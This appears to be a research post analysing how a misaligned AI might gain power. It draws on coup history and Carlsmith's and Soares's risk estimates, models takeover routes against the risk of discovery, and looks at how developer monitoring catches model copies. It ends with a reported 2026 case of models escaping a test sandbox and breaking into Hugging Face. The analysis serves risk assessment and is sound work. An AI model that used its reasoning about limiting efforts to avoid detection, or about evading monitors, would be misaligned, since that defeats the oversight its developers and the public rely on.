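Armed groups that reach parliament often don't stay there. *Transitioning Guerrillas*, a study of Colombia's former FARC rebels, cites earlier research showing that many parties founded by former rebels soon become irrelevant or dissolve. The FARC's party won less than 1% of the vote in 2018 and sat in Congress only because the peace agreement had reserved ten seats for it. One exception is the FMLN, which fought the government of El Salvador until 1992 and won the presidency in 2009 with 51.3% of the vote.

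It is also unclear whether running a party changes how a group fights. Matanock suggests in *What We Know about Militant Groups as Political Parties* that armed groups may use less violence while they contest elections. But she also cites evidence that voting and violence tend to go together in conflicts over territory, as they did in Northern Ireland. Groups that contest elections probably already differ from those that don't, for instance in how many supporters they have, so simply comparing the two doesn't show what effect elections have.

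### The failed plotters nobody remembers

Two retired officers who turned to force around the same time as Hitler and Chávez never came to power. Bruno Ernst Buchrucker, a retired major, led a failed uprising against the German government in Küstrin five weeks before Hitler's putsch. A court sentenced him to ten years for treason, and he went free under an amnesty after four. Jaime Salinas Sedó, a retired Peruvian general, tried to overthrow President Fujimori nine months after Chávez's coup, but the government discovered the plot and arrested him.

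Buchrucker and Hitler attacked the same government in the same autumn, and both got out of prison early. Leniency didn't bring Buchrucker to power, though he received less of it than Hitler, so Hitler's case alone doesn't show that lenient judges let failed rebels come back.

This is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to attract attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 movements try to seize power and fail, and six of them later govern. A historian who studies only those six will correctly find that all of them recovered from a failure, even though only 3% of the 200 did. Only the 3% figure helps to predict what will happen after the next failed coup.

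Lists such as RAND's and Matanock's reduce this bias but don't remove it. Both include only groups that someone noticed, so they omit plots that the police ended before the members had chosen a name. This makes armed movements look more durable than they are. The lists also err in the other direction, because they would omit any conspiracy that stayed secret and got what it wanted through quiet influence, and nobody knows how many of those there have been.

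### What would carry over to an AI?

All four movements registered parties, owned property and had the right to a trial. An AI isn't a legal person, so it could not stand for election or be one of Matanock's eligible candidates. Hitler was also ineligible at the start of 1932, because he was not a German citizen. He could run for president that spring only because Nazis in the state government of Brunswick gave him an official post that made him a citizen.

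A misaligned AI could support human politicians, openly or in secret. According to Matanock and Staniland's account of how groups choose between the two, an actor that expects repression and has little public support has reason to prefer secrecy.

Amnesty would be harder for an AI to replace. Hitler spent about thirteen months in custody and Chávez about two years, and each came out with the same aims and a bigger reputation. A developer that discovers its model has been plotting doesn't have to give it a trial or a release date. It can switch the model off or retrain it, and retraining may change the model's aims. When the British stopped Sands from sitting in parliament, other republicans were still free to take his place, whereas a developer that withdraws a model stops every copy on its own computers at once.

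Still, Neithardt and Caldera were lenient because they wanted something or sympathised with someone. Papen restored the SA, knowing full well what it was, because he thought Hitler would be useful to him. People at an AI company might have similar reasons for leniency. A manager may be reluctant to discard a model that cost billions of dollars to train, and may persuade himself that a small correction is enough. Customers may also want the model back, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

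The AI's biggest disadvantage may be its lack of a constituency. In 1983 about 100,000 people voted for Sinn Féin. Most of them would never have hidden a gun, but voting was secret and took a few minutes, and they had grievances older than the party. An AI seeking power has no comparable population behind it. Chatbot followers are fewer and more scattered, and the AI would usually need them to do something riskier than vote. That could change if a large movement for AI rights developed, because people could then support an AI's interests lawfully without knowing or caring what else it was doing.

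Hitler and Chávez both recovered because a crisis they hadn't caused made people willing to take a chance on them. This is the part of the record that applies most easily to AI, because it has little to do with elections. An AI could benefit from a war or a depression without winning votes if a frightened government or company gave it more authority than it would in a normal year.

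## How much does each added route raise the chance that one succeeds?

Suppose an AI has five routes to power, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% if the routes are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or fail together. If they are partly linked, it could be in between, such as 30%. It could even fall below 20% if pursuing all five leaves the AI too few resources for each. These percentages, like those in the route examples below, are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out the chance that the AI is discovered, which grows with the number of routes it pursues.

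### Independent routes

Two routes are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The chance that at least one of several independent routes succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. Each of the five has an 80% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. For n independent routes that each have a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

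Each new route adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones fail. The second adds 16 percentage points and the fifth about 8. The total keeps rising, though, and would reach 89% with ten such routes. So someone can think each plan would probably fail and still conclude that the AI would probably succeed. The same formula applies to retries, as long as nothing changes between attempts.

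### Routes that succeed or fail together

Real routes aren't independent, since many of them share prerequisites such as computing power. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world's defences are weak. Each route has a two-thirds chance of working if they are weak, and no chance if they are strong. Each route's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of the five works is at most 30%, because they all fail when the defences are strong.

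| Number of routes | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all depend on weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 49% | 28.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 30.0% |

In the right-hand column, the second route is worth having, but the next eight add about three points between them.

Each failure also lowers the chance that the remaining routes will work, because it is evidence that defences are strong. After the first route fails, the chance that defences are weak drops from 30% to 12.5%, so the second route's chance of working drops from 20% to about 8%. After two failures, the third route has about a 3% chance. These chances drop even if nobody noticed the attempts or improved any defence.

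Dependence between routes can also work in the AI's favour. If a guard can watch only four of five doors and leaves a random one unwatched each night, a burglar who tries one door has a 20% chance of getting in, while a gang that tries all five is certain to succeed. A pessimist could argue that real defenders resemble this guard, because money and attention spent on protecting banks can't be spent on protecting laboratories.

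If we don't know how the routes depend on each other, we can say only that the chance of at least one success is no lower than that of the most likely route and no higher than the sum of all the routes' chances, capped at 100%. Five routes with a 20% chance each could therefore give a combined chance anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if all five always succeed or fail together, and 100% if no two can succeed together, because their chances then add up.

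### Dividing the same resources

An AI with a fixed amount of money and computing power has to divide it among its routes. Suppose putting everything into one route gives a 20% chance of success, and putting in a fifth of the resources gives a fifth of that chance. Five independent routes at 4% each then give an 18.5% chance that at least one succeeds, slightly less than the single route. If they also depend on weak defences, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 15%.

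Splitting resources across routes can raise the chance that at least one succeeds if the first resources put into a route help more than later ones. Suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of success if it put everything into one route. Five independent routes, each with a fifth of the resources, would match that if each had about a 4.4% chance. If each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 41%. Persuasion may work well with a small share of resources, because sending messages takes little effort and the first few helpers may be the most useful. Building a chip factory does not, because a factory that is one-fifth built can't make chips.

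An AI would face this trade-off differently from a human conspiracy. It can copy its skills, so it doesn't have to choose which route gets its only expert. But copying doesn't produce computing power, money or trustworthy helpers.

### Steps that look like routes

The formula also assumes that a single success is enough. An AI that has earned a fortune may still need people and robots to take over the world. If each of the five routes independently had a 20% chance of success and the AI needed at least three to succeed, its chance would be about 6%. If it needed all five, its chance would be about 0.03%. The fictional Sable's thefts, helpers and laboratories are mostly necessary steps, so listing more of them makes its plan look harder to complete.

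The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the list of routes. Theft from banks and theft from cryptocurrency exchanges could be two routes or one. If each of Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms were an independent route with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 91%, but he never treats them that way.

### Soares's argument is about humanity's failures

Nate Soares's essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* looks like a natural source for the claim that an AI would have many ways to win. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He wrote the essay for people who thought his prediction required an unlikely chain of events. He argues that survival requires one instead, because so many things have to go right.

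Some of these things concern the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early AGI to prevent disaster, a leading organisation has to know about it and accept it, and governments must not interfere. On the technical side, researchers have to foresee every lethal problem with time left to solve it. The organisations have to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking their technology.

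If five such things each had an independent 80% chance of going right, all five would go right 33% of the time, and ruin would follow the other 67% of the time. Five routes with a 20% chance of success each give the same numbers, but here the 20% is the chance of a human mistake. Ruin can therefore have five possible causes even if no AI is hedging across five routes.

Soares agrees that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on humanity's general competence. A civilisation that can solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he lists, he says, they can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he is pessimistic about human competence too, and cites the American government's early response to COVID, when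 it banned private testing. His argument therefore depends much more on his judgement of human competence than on the length of the list.

In a comment on the essay, titotal objects that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replies that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He points to the board game Go, where a human last beat the best AI only about a year after an AI first beat a professional.

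If Bensinger is right, an early AGI would win so easily that it would hardly need a second route. The number of routes might matter a great deal if titotal is right, but we can't tell from a list of human failures how many routes the AI has or how good they are.

### Carlsmith's multiplied premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report instead estimates the chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 he published *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which compares his estimates with those of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events.

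| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford advanced AIs that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of those in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
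| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith warns readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises give overall probabilities from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regards the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since somebody might, for example, build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive.

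An AI's routes to power matter mainly to the fifth premise, disempowerment. If hedging made that premise certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5% to about 13%. The superforecasters' total would rise from 0.2% to about 4%, because disempowerment is the premise they doubt most. A good argument that hedging works could therefore raise their estimate by a much larger factor than his.

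Better routes might also raise the probability of the fourth premise, since an AI with more ways to gain power could do more damage. If both premises were certain, Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would be about 20%, which is still unlikely because of his doubts about the other premises.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't trust this kind of multiplication. His main example, described in the entry *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which makes about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%. With two stages left, Silver's method would have put it at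 25% at most.

Silver's figure of 2% may have been reasonable in August. Yudkowsky complains that Silver didn't raise the odds of the later stages to account for success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, an AI whose first two routes have failed is probably in a worse position than it had estimated. People find it hard to adjust their estimates this much for successes or failures they are only imagining.

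Yudkowsky calls this method of splitting an event into stages "doomed" and adds that some stages may turn out to be unnecessary. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the final convention fight that Silver had counted as a stage. People also dislike giving very high or very low probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, made this complaint about Carlsmith's estimate. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about even odds, and so end up near 1 in 64 (1.5%) with six steps or 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own quick guesses showed the same effect, giving a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six, although he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

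Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Another of Yudkowsky's examples had been Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and he saw only one plausible way for a frozen person to be revived. He conceded that the first version of his estimate had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone made failure 75% likely. But Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing, while businesses routinely use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something. According to Kaufman, they do much better that way than by guessing the total.

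Carlsmith answers in his replies to Soares that some events do need several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. Where a hidden cause links several steps, he would make that cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, that premise might be that Trump was a very good campaigner.

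Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate for all six together was 1%. The difference is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but it is weak evidence because the median for each premise can come from a different person, so the medians need not multiply to the median for the whole. Even 1% is low, so multiplication alone doesn't explain why the superforecasters are less worried than Carlsmith.

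People also make the opposite mistake. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people often fail to multiply the chances of independent steps when they should. TFD argues in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that a long list of alternatives can exaggerate a risk, much as a long list of stages can hide one. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, but a forecaster gives each one 10% because anything lower would sound overconfident to her. The true chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, but her estimates imply 65%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this calculation. People just call the case disjunctive, which hides the exaggeration.

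### What more routes cannot change

Every route requires an AI that is capable of long, competent plans and wants power badly enough to take it from people. The AI must also be able to act in the world and keep running for as long as its plan takes. Sienicki and Sienicki list similar conditions for a catastrophe that an AI brings about by itself, including capability, autonomy, access and persistence. They add that evidence for one step of a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest.

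More routes can make some of these conditions less demanding. An AI that is a poor hacker may be a good persuader, so a less capable AI may be dangerous in a world with more routes. But a tenth way of making money doesn't make the AI more likely to want to disempower humanity, or people more likely to deploy such an AI.

The routes also face some of the same opposition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a future in which defenders have AIs of their own and are much better at detecting and resisting dangerous behaviour than they were in 2021. A route that avoids one defence may still be harder because defenders have improved in general.

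However many routes the AI has, its chance of success can't exceed the chance that all the shared conditions hold. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the chance that his first three premises all hold is about 21%. If developers halved that chance, for example by making safe AIs easier to build, they would also halve the chance of takeover by every route that depends on those premises, including routes nobody has thought of.

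## How does the risk of being caught grow with the number of efforts?

The formula for the chance that at least one of several independent routes succeeds also gives the chance that at least one is discovered. If people have an independent 20% chance of discovering each of five efforts, they have a 67% chance of discovering at least one. Adding efforts therefore raises both the AI's chance of success and its risk of exposure, and we have to calculate the two together to see which matters more.

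### If one discovery ends everything

Imagine a gang whose members each prepare a burglary for the same night. Each burglary has a chance p of working if the police leave the gang alone until then. The police also have a chance q of catching each burglar during his preparations, and if they catch one, they arrest them all. The gang gets something only if the police catch nobody and at least one burglary works. If the burglaries are otherwise independent, the chance of that with n of them is

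P(n) = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ](1 − q)ⁿ

Each added burglary raises the first factor and lowers the second. The table applies the formula to an AI's efforts, using illustrative values of p = 30% and q = 20%.

| Efforts | At least one succeeds | People discover the AI | All fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | 34% | 49% | 18% |
| 4 | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 6% |

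The AI's chance of success would rise until it had three efforts and then fall, reaching 10% with ten. The third effort adds only one percentage point to the chance of success, but it adds 13 points to the chance of exposure. An AI that could go back to its ordinary work after an unnoticed failure might therefore prefer to stop at two.

To find out when a second effort pays, compare P(2) with P(1). One effort succeeds with chance p(1 − q). Two efforts succeed with chance p(2 − p)(1 − q)², because 1 − (1 − p)² is the same as p(2 − p). Dividing both by p(1 − q) shows that the second effort pays if (2 − p)(1 − q) is greater than 1, or in other words if

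q < (1 − p)/(2 − p)

If p is 30%, a second effort is worth making as long as q is below 41%. If p is 90%, q has to be below 9%. The second effort helps only if the first fails, but it can expose the AI even when the first would have worked. An AI therefore has less reason to hedge the more confident it is in its best plan. Even if its plans are very poor, a second effort is never worth making when q is above 50%.

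The more efforts the AI already has under way, the lower a new one's risk of discovery must be for it to help. If each effort has a 30% chance of working, a third helps only if its risk of discovery is below 22%, and a fourth only if its risk is below 14%. The AI's second-best plan will probably also be worse than its best. If the best has a 30% chance of working and the second only 10%, adding the second helps only if its risk of discovery is below 19%.

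The formula also assumes that the efforts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that each route has a 20% chance of working, but all of them depend on the world's defences being weak, as in the earlier example. With the same 20% risk of discovery per effort, the AI's chance of success is 16% with one effort, 17% with two and 15% with three. The second effort adds almost nothing and the third leaves the AI worse off, because each effort adds its own risk of discovery even though all of them depend on the same weakness.

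### Efforts that people notice or miss together

The burglary model assumes that each effort has its own separate chance of being discovered, and that any discovery ends all of them (complete spillover). The next table shows what happens when either assumption changes, again with p = 30% and q = 20%.

| Efforts | Separate discoveries, each ends everything | Separate discoveries, each ends one effort | People notice all or none |
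|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 | 34% | 56% | 53% |
| 4 | 31% | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 27% | 75% | 67% |

Without spillover, each effort has a 24% chance of both escaping notice and working. The chance that three efforts all fail is 0.76³, or 44%, so at least one succeeds 56% of the time. In this case, each added effort always raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

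In the last column, detection is perfectly correlated, so people notice either all of the efforts (20% of the time) or none of them (80%). When they notice none, three efforts have a 66% chance of producing at least one success, which makes the overall chance 53% (80% of 66%). More efforts raise the overall chance here too, but never above 80%.

Correlated detection weakens the compounding argument, which assumes that each effort gives defenders an independent chance to catch the AI. If a night watchman either sleeps through the whole shift or sees everything, a gang of three is no more likely to be seen than a single burglar. If three efforts each have an independent 20% chance of being discovered, people would discover at least one 49% of the time. With perfect correlation they would do so only 20% of the time, although the average number discovered is 0.6 in both cases.

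Spillover strengthens the argument because catching one effort can end them all. Even partial spillover lowers the AI's chance of success. With two efforts, that chance is 42% if there is no spillover, 37% if discovering one effort ends the other half the time, and 33% if it always does.

An optimist who says that people would find an AI's efforts "together" could therefore mean two different things. They could mean that finding one effort leads investigators to others, which gives the AI good reason to limit how many it makes. Or they could mean that one monitoring system watches all the efforts and catches either all of them or none, in which case the AI might as well try everything at once. When detection is perfectly correlated in this way, spillover from one discovery to another makes no further difference, because if one effort is found, the rest are too.

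### When success and discovery race each other

The burglars all had to stay hidden until the same night. Some of an AI's efforts could succeed sooner, possibly before anyone discovers any of them.

Suppose each effort has a constant chance of about 3% per month of succeeding and 2% per month of being discovered, and whichever happens first decides the outcome. With one effort, the chance that success comes first is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. Five efforts together succeed at 15% per month and are discovered at 10% per month, so the chance is 15/(15 + 10), again 60%. In general, if each of n efforts has a success rate of λ and a discovery rate of μ, the chance is nλ/(nλ + nμ). The n cancels out, so the chance doesn't depend on the number of efforts.

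The number of efforts changes only how soon the first event comes. One effort takes 20 months on average to reach it, while five take 4 months. Either way, the AI accumulates 20 months of exposure on average, because five efforts run for a fifth of the time. In the burglary model, by contrast, each additional effort adds its full risk of discovery.

Succeeding sooner helps the AI if it has a deadline. If its developer will replace it in a year, one effort gives it a 27% chance of succeeding by then, and five give it a 57% chance. The chance that people discover it within the year also rises, from 18% to 38%.

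The better model depends on the kind of effort. A fraud might bring in money on any day, but a chip factory produces nothing for years, and during that time anyone might ask who is building it. Several such projects therefore come closer to the burglary model.

*Terror Queues* (2026), a set of slides on counter-terrorism, describes a similar race, except that the rate at which agents detect a plot depends on how many agents are free. Each undetected plot leads to an attack at a constant rate. An agent who finds a plot stays busy until someone stops it, so each extra plot can leave fewer agents to look for the others and make those more likely to succeed. Hiring more informants foils more plots, but each new informant adds less than the last.

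This way of overloading the defenders works only if the other plots survive the discovery of the first. A developer who responds to the first discovery by switching off the model would stop the others without having to find them. Software may also do much of the searching, though people still have to read its warnings and decide what to do.

### How fast do human conspiracies leak?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) applies a similar formula to human secrets, mainly to show that claims such as the faking of the Moon landings require too many people to keep quiet. It assumes that each conspirator has the same small chance of giving away the secret in any year, independently of the others, and that one leak is enough to expose it. Unless the group is enormous, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the yearly risk.

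Grimes estimated the chance of a leak from three real cases. The first is PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second is the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated so they could observe the disease. The third is the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which helped to convict innocent people. Grimes assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards from that to estimate the chance of a leak.

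| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure. For ten years the limit is about 1,250 people, and for a century it is 125. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit would be about 42 people.

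Critics found a mistake in Grimes's equations for groups that shrink over time. In those equations, the chance that the secret had already come out fell as conspirators died. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" Grimes (2016) replaced the equations in *Correction* and kept his conclusions, which mostly concern groups of constant size. Robbins agrees that the mistake made little difference to those conclusions.

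The number of people assumed to be involved is a more serious problem. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's whole staff, and Robbins thinks the number involved might be closer to hundreds or even tens. Grimes chose high numbers on purpose to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt, since they make each person look better at keeping secrets. But if only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a leak rate per person a hundred times higher. His lowest rate is therefore a poor guide to a small group in which everybody knows the secret.

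Using only secrets that came out biases the estimate in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that remain hidden, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies fail. He also doubts that three such different cases can represent the rest. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals.

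Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who says that no conspirator exposed any of the three secrets. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had not taken part in the misconduct. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a worried official at the health service that ran it. Hagen replies that both were still insiders, if not conspirators. Even so, their cases are more like a colleague noticing wrongdoing than a participant confessing to it. Noticing wasn't enough by itself, since Whitehurst's superiors ignored the several hundred letters he sent them over about five years.

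Exposure doesn't always mean failure. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have what they want. PRISM had been collecting data for about six years when Snowden revealed it. Discovery might likewise not matter to an AI that had already succeeded.

Grimes's three cases also can't show whether larger groups are more likely to be caught. The FBI secret, with 500 people, lasted exactly as long as the PRISM secret, with 30,000. Grimes's formula fits both by giving each FBI employee a leak rate 60 times that of each PRISM employee. The larger group may have been better at secrecy, but three cases are too few to tell. The model assumes that risk rises with numbers, so this can't count as a finding. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) also assumes constant, independent risks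 in an expanded version of the model.

### Do larger terrorist plots fail more often?

Studies of terrorist plots offer a better test, because they include plots of different sizes and some that succeeded. Gordon Woo of the risk-modelling firm RMS put the chance that the authorities stop a plot at 26% for one operative, 78% for five and 95% for ten, according to Canadian Underwriter's *The larger the terrorist cells, the easier to foil the plot* (2010). But these figures come from a model. If each operative has an independent 26% chance of exposing the plot, the compounding formula gives 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%, for five and 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95%, for ten. Woo's figures match these results so closely that they can't count as separate evidence for the formula.

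In *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, studied 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. It found that plots succeeded more often when they had more participants, but less often when they needed more preparation.

| Feature of the plot | Wholly or partly successful |
|---|---|
| One participant | 50% |
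| Two or three participants | 61% |
| Four or more participants | 73% |
| Up to two known preparatory acts | 68% |
| Three to five | 61% |
| Six to ten | 54% |
| More than ten | 23.5% |

START suggests that a plot needs roughly the same number of preparatory acts, such as meetings or weapon purchases, however many people take part. A lone plotter has to do everything himself, while members of a group can divide the work so that no one person attracts much attention. The researchers call this explanation "largely conjecture".

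Part of the apparent effect of preparation may come from how it gets recorded. Researchers learn about preparatory acts mostly from investigations and indictments, and prosecutors have good reason to list every meeting of a plot that the police infiltrated. A bomber who succeeds and is never caught may have prepared just as much without anyone recording it. The plots also differed in more than the number of participants. Environmental extremists were behind a quarter of them, and if they tended to work in groups and choose easy targets, the apparent effect of group size might come from their choice of targets.

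Success didn't fall steadily with preparation time either. Plots with up to three weeks of known preparation succeeded 83% of the time, those with three to four months only 38%, and those with more than four months 60%. If every plot faced the same constant risk of discovery, the longest plots should have done worst. The plotters who took longest may have been more careful, or may have waited months between actions, which would have given the police little to notice.

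A second study, START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), covers 121 plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. "Lone wolves" had at least some success in 63% of their plots and did better than teams, the opposite of the earlier result.

The definition explains some of the difference. A plotter counts as a lone wolf here only if he has not met anyone he took to be a fellow supporter. A man who gives himself away by telling his plan to an undercover agent therefore no longer counts as one. Two-thirds of the plots involved only one person, but only 14% involved a true lone wolf. In this study, whether the plotter looked for company seems to matter more than how many people carried out the plot.

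In the same study, surveillance was the main reason foiled plots were discovered in 36% of cases, informants in 29%, tip-offs from the community in 14%, a separate investigation in 4%, and tip-offs from family in 3%. In 61 of the 114 cases with enough information, the authorities found out while the plotters were still only talking about what they wanted to do. Some of those plots might have come to nothing if undercover officers hadn't offered weapons.

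Other studies give ordinary people more of the credit. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. Observations by the police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots, according to The American Prospect's *Stopping Domestic Terror*, though the study used public sources and may have missed work by intelligence agencies. In a larger project on more than 600 plots for mass attacks, public reporting prevented almost two-thirds of those that failed, according to the US Office of Justice Programs. The public probably matters less in the jihadist cases because the authorities were already watching many of the suspects. So the same plot can face very different risks of being caught, depending on whether anyone already suspects the plotter.

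These studies also provide little evidence about large conspiracies, because most recent plotters act alone. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counts 74 attacks and disrupted plots in 2025, involving only 92 people. Studies that count only attacks also miss foiled plots, and *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley) finds that this omission can change a study's results.

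For a hedging AI, the number of preparatory acts is probably the most relevant measure in these studies, despite its flaws. An effort becomes risky when it needs purchases, messages or meetings that someone else can see. Three efforts that each need one bank transfer may be safer than a single effort that needs forty deliveries. In the formulas above, q would then differ between efforts, so the AI's total risk could not be calculated from the number of efforts alone.

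### Why copies are different from conspirators

Karnofsky imagined several hundred million copies of an AI working together. If 300 million copies each leaked at Grimes's lowest rate, there would be about 1,200 leaks a year, or one every seven hours, so a conspiracy among them would be exposed within a day.

But Grimes assumes that conspirators leak independently, which may not be true of copies of one model. Among a thousand people, there is probably someone with a guilty conscience, a grudge or a drinking problem. A thousand copies of a model have the same weights, so they probably share most of their dispositions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain model would confess if asked directly. If all its copies would respond the same way, the chance that at least one confesses is still 10%, however many there are. Among a thousand people with independent 10% chances, at least one would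 almost certainly confess.

Correlated detection can also help the defenders. If a developer finds a question that makes one copy confess, it can ask all the others the same question. It can also question a single copy thousands of times from the same starting point, whereas a human suspect remembers the last interview and may have gotten legal advice since.

But copies don't always behave alike. In AISI's hacking exercise, only a small minority of runs involved unsanctioned actions. A copy's behavior depends on its task, on what it has read and partly on chance. The risk of a rare slip could therefore grow with the number of copies, even if the chance that copies are generally willing to confess doesn't. If one conversation in a million revealed the plan, 300 million conversations would reveal it about 300 times, although someone would still have to notice and believe it.

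Copies would also avoid some of the most common ways that human plotters get caught. They have no relatives who might worry and report them, and they don't need to look for like-minded strangers who might turn out to be police officers. But a developer can record everything written by a copy on the developer's computers, which is more than the police can usually learn about a suspect. A copy on someone else's hardware would be harder to watch. The risk for each copy may therefore depend more on where it runs than on how many others there are.

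The human evidence applies most directly to efforts that rely on human helpers, who can gossip, regret what they did or quarrel over money. If an AI had 100 helpers who knew what they were involved in, and each independently had a 1% chance per year of telling someone, there would be a 63% chance that at least one talked within a year.

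## Does the discovery of one effort expose the others?

When people find one of an AI's efforts, the others survive only if the search stops there. The detection formulas need a number for how much one discovery exposes the others, but they don't supply it. The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. None of these break-ins was a bid for power, but their dates show how long each one went unnoticed and whether finding one led people to another.

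### Why one find could lead to more

An AI developer that catches a model in one effort to gain power can look for others by going through its records of what the model wrote and did. Auditors usually do the same when they catch a clerk with one forged receipt, checking every other receipt the clerk has filed.

Catching one copy of a model misbehaving also gives the developer leads to others, because copies tend to behave alike. If one copy misbehaves when it gets an impossible task, the developer can check every other copy that had such a task, and other models that went through the same training.

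But a search like this mostly finds efforts similar to the one already discovered. The auditor checking receipts won't notice that the clerk has also been reading the director's letters. If people catch an AI breaking into one bank, they are therefore more likely to discover its other break-ins than its honest shop or its political allies. The search also covers only the developer's records, so it may miss copies of the AI on other people's machines.

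### Why it could stop there

An auditor who finds a forged receipt starts searching for others only if she knows it is a forgery. If she takes it for a clerical mistake, she corrects the figure and moves on. Similarly, most odd events on a computer network are mistakes or faults, so it is usually sensible to treat them that way.

Someone who does understand what they have found may not tell others. A company may want to check the facts first, or it may fear lawsuits and bad press. Until it shares the discovery, other companies have less reason to search their own records.

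The evidence may also be split between the victim and the developer. The victim of a break-in can tell that somebody got in but not who it was, and a developer who sees its model behaving strangely can't tell whom it has harmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part, but without its usual safeguards.

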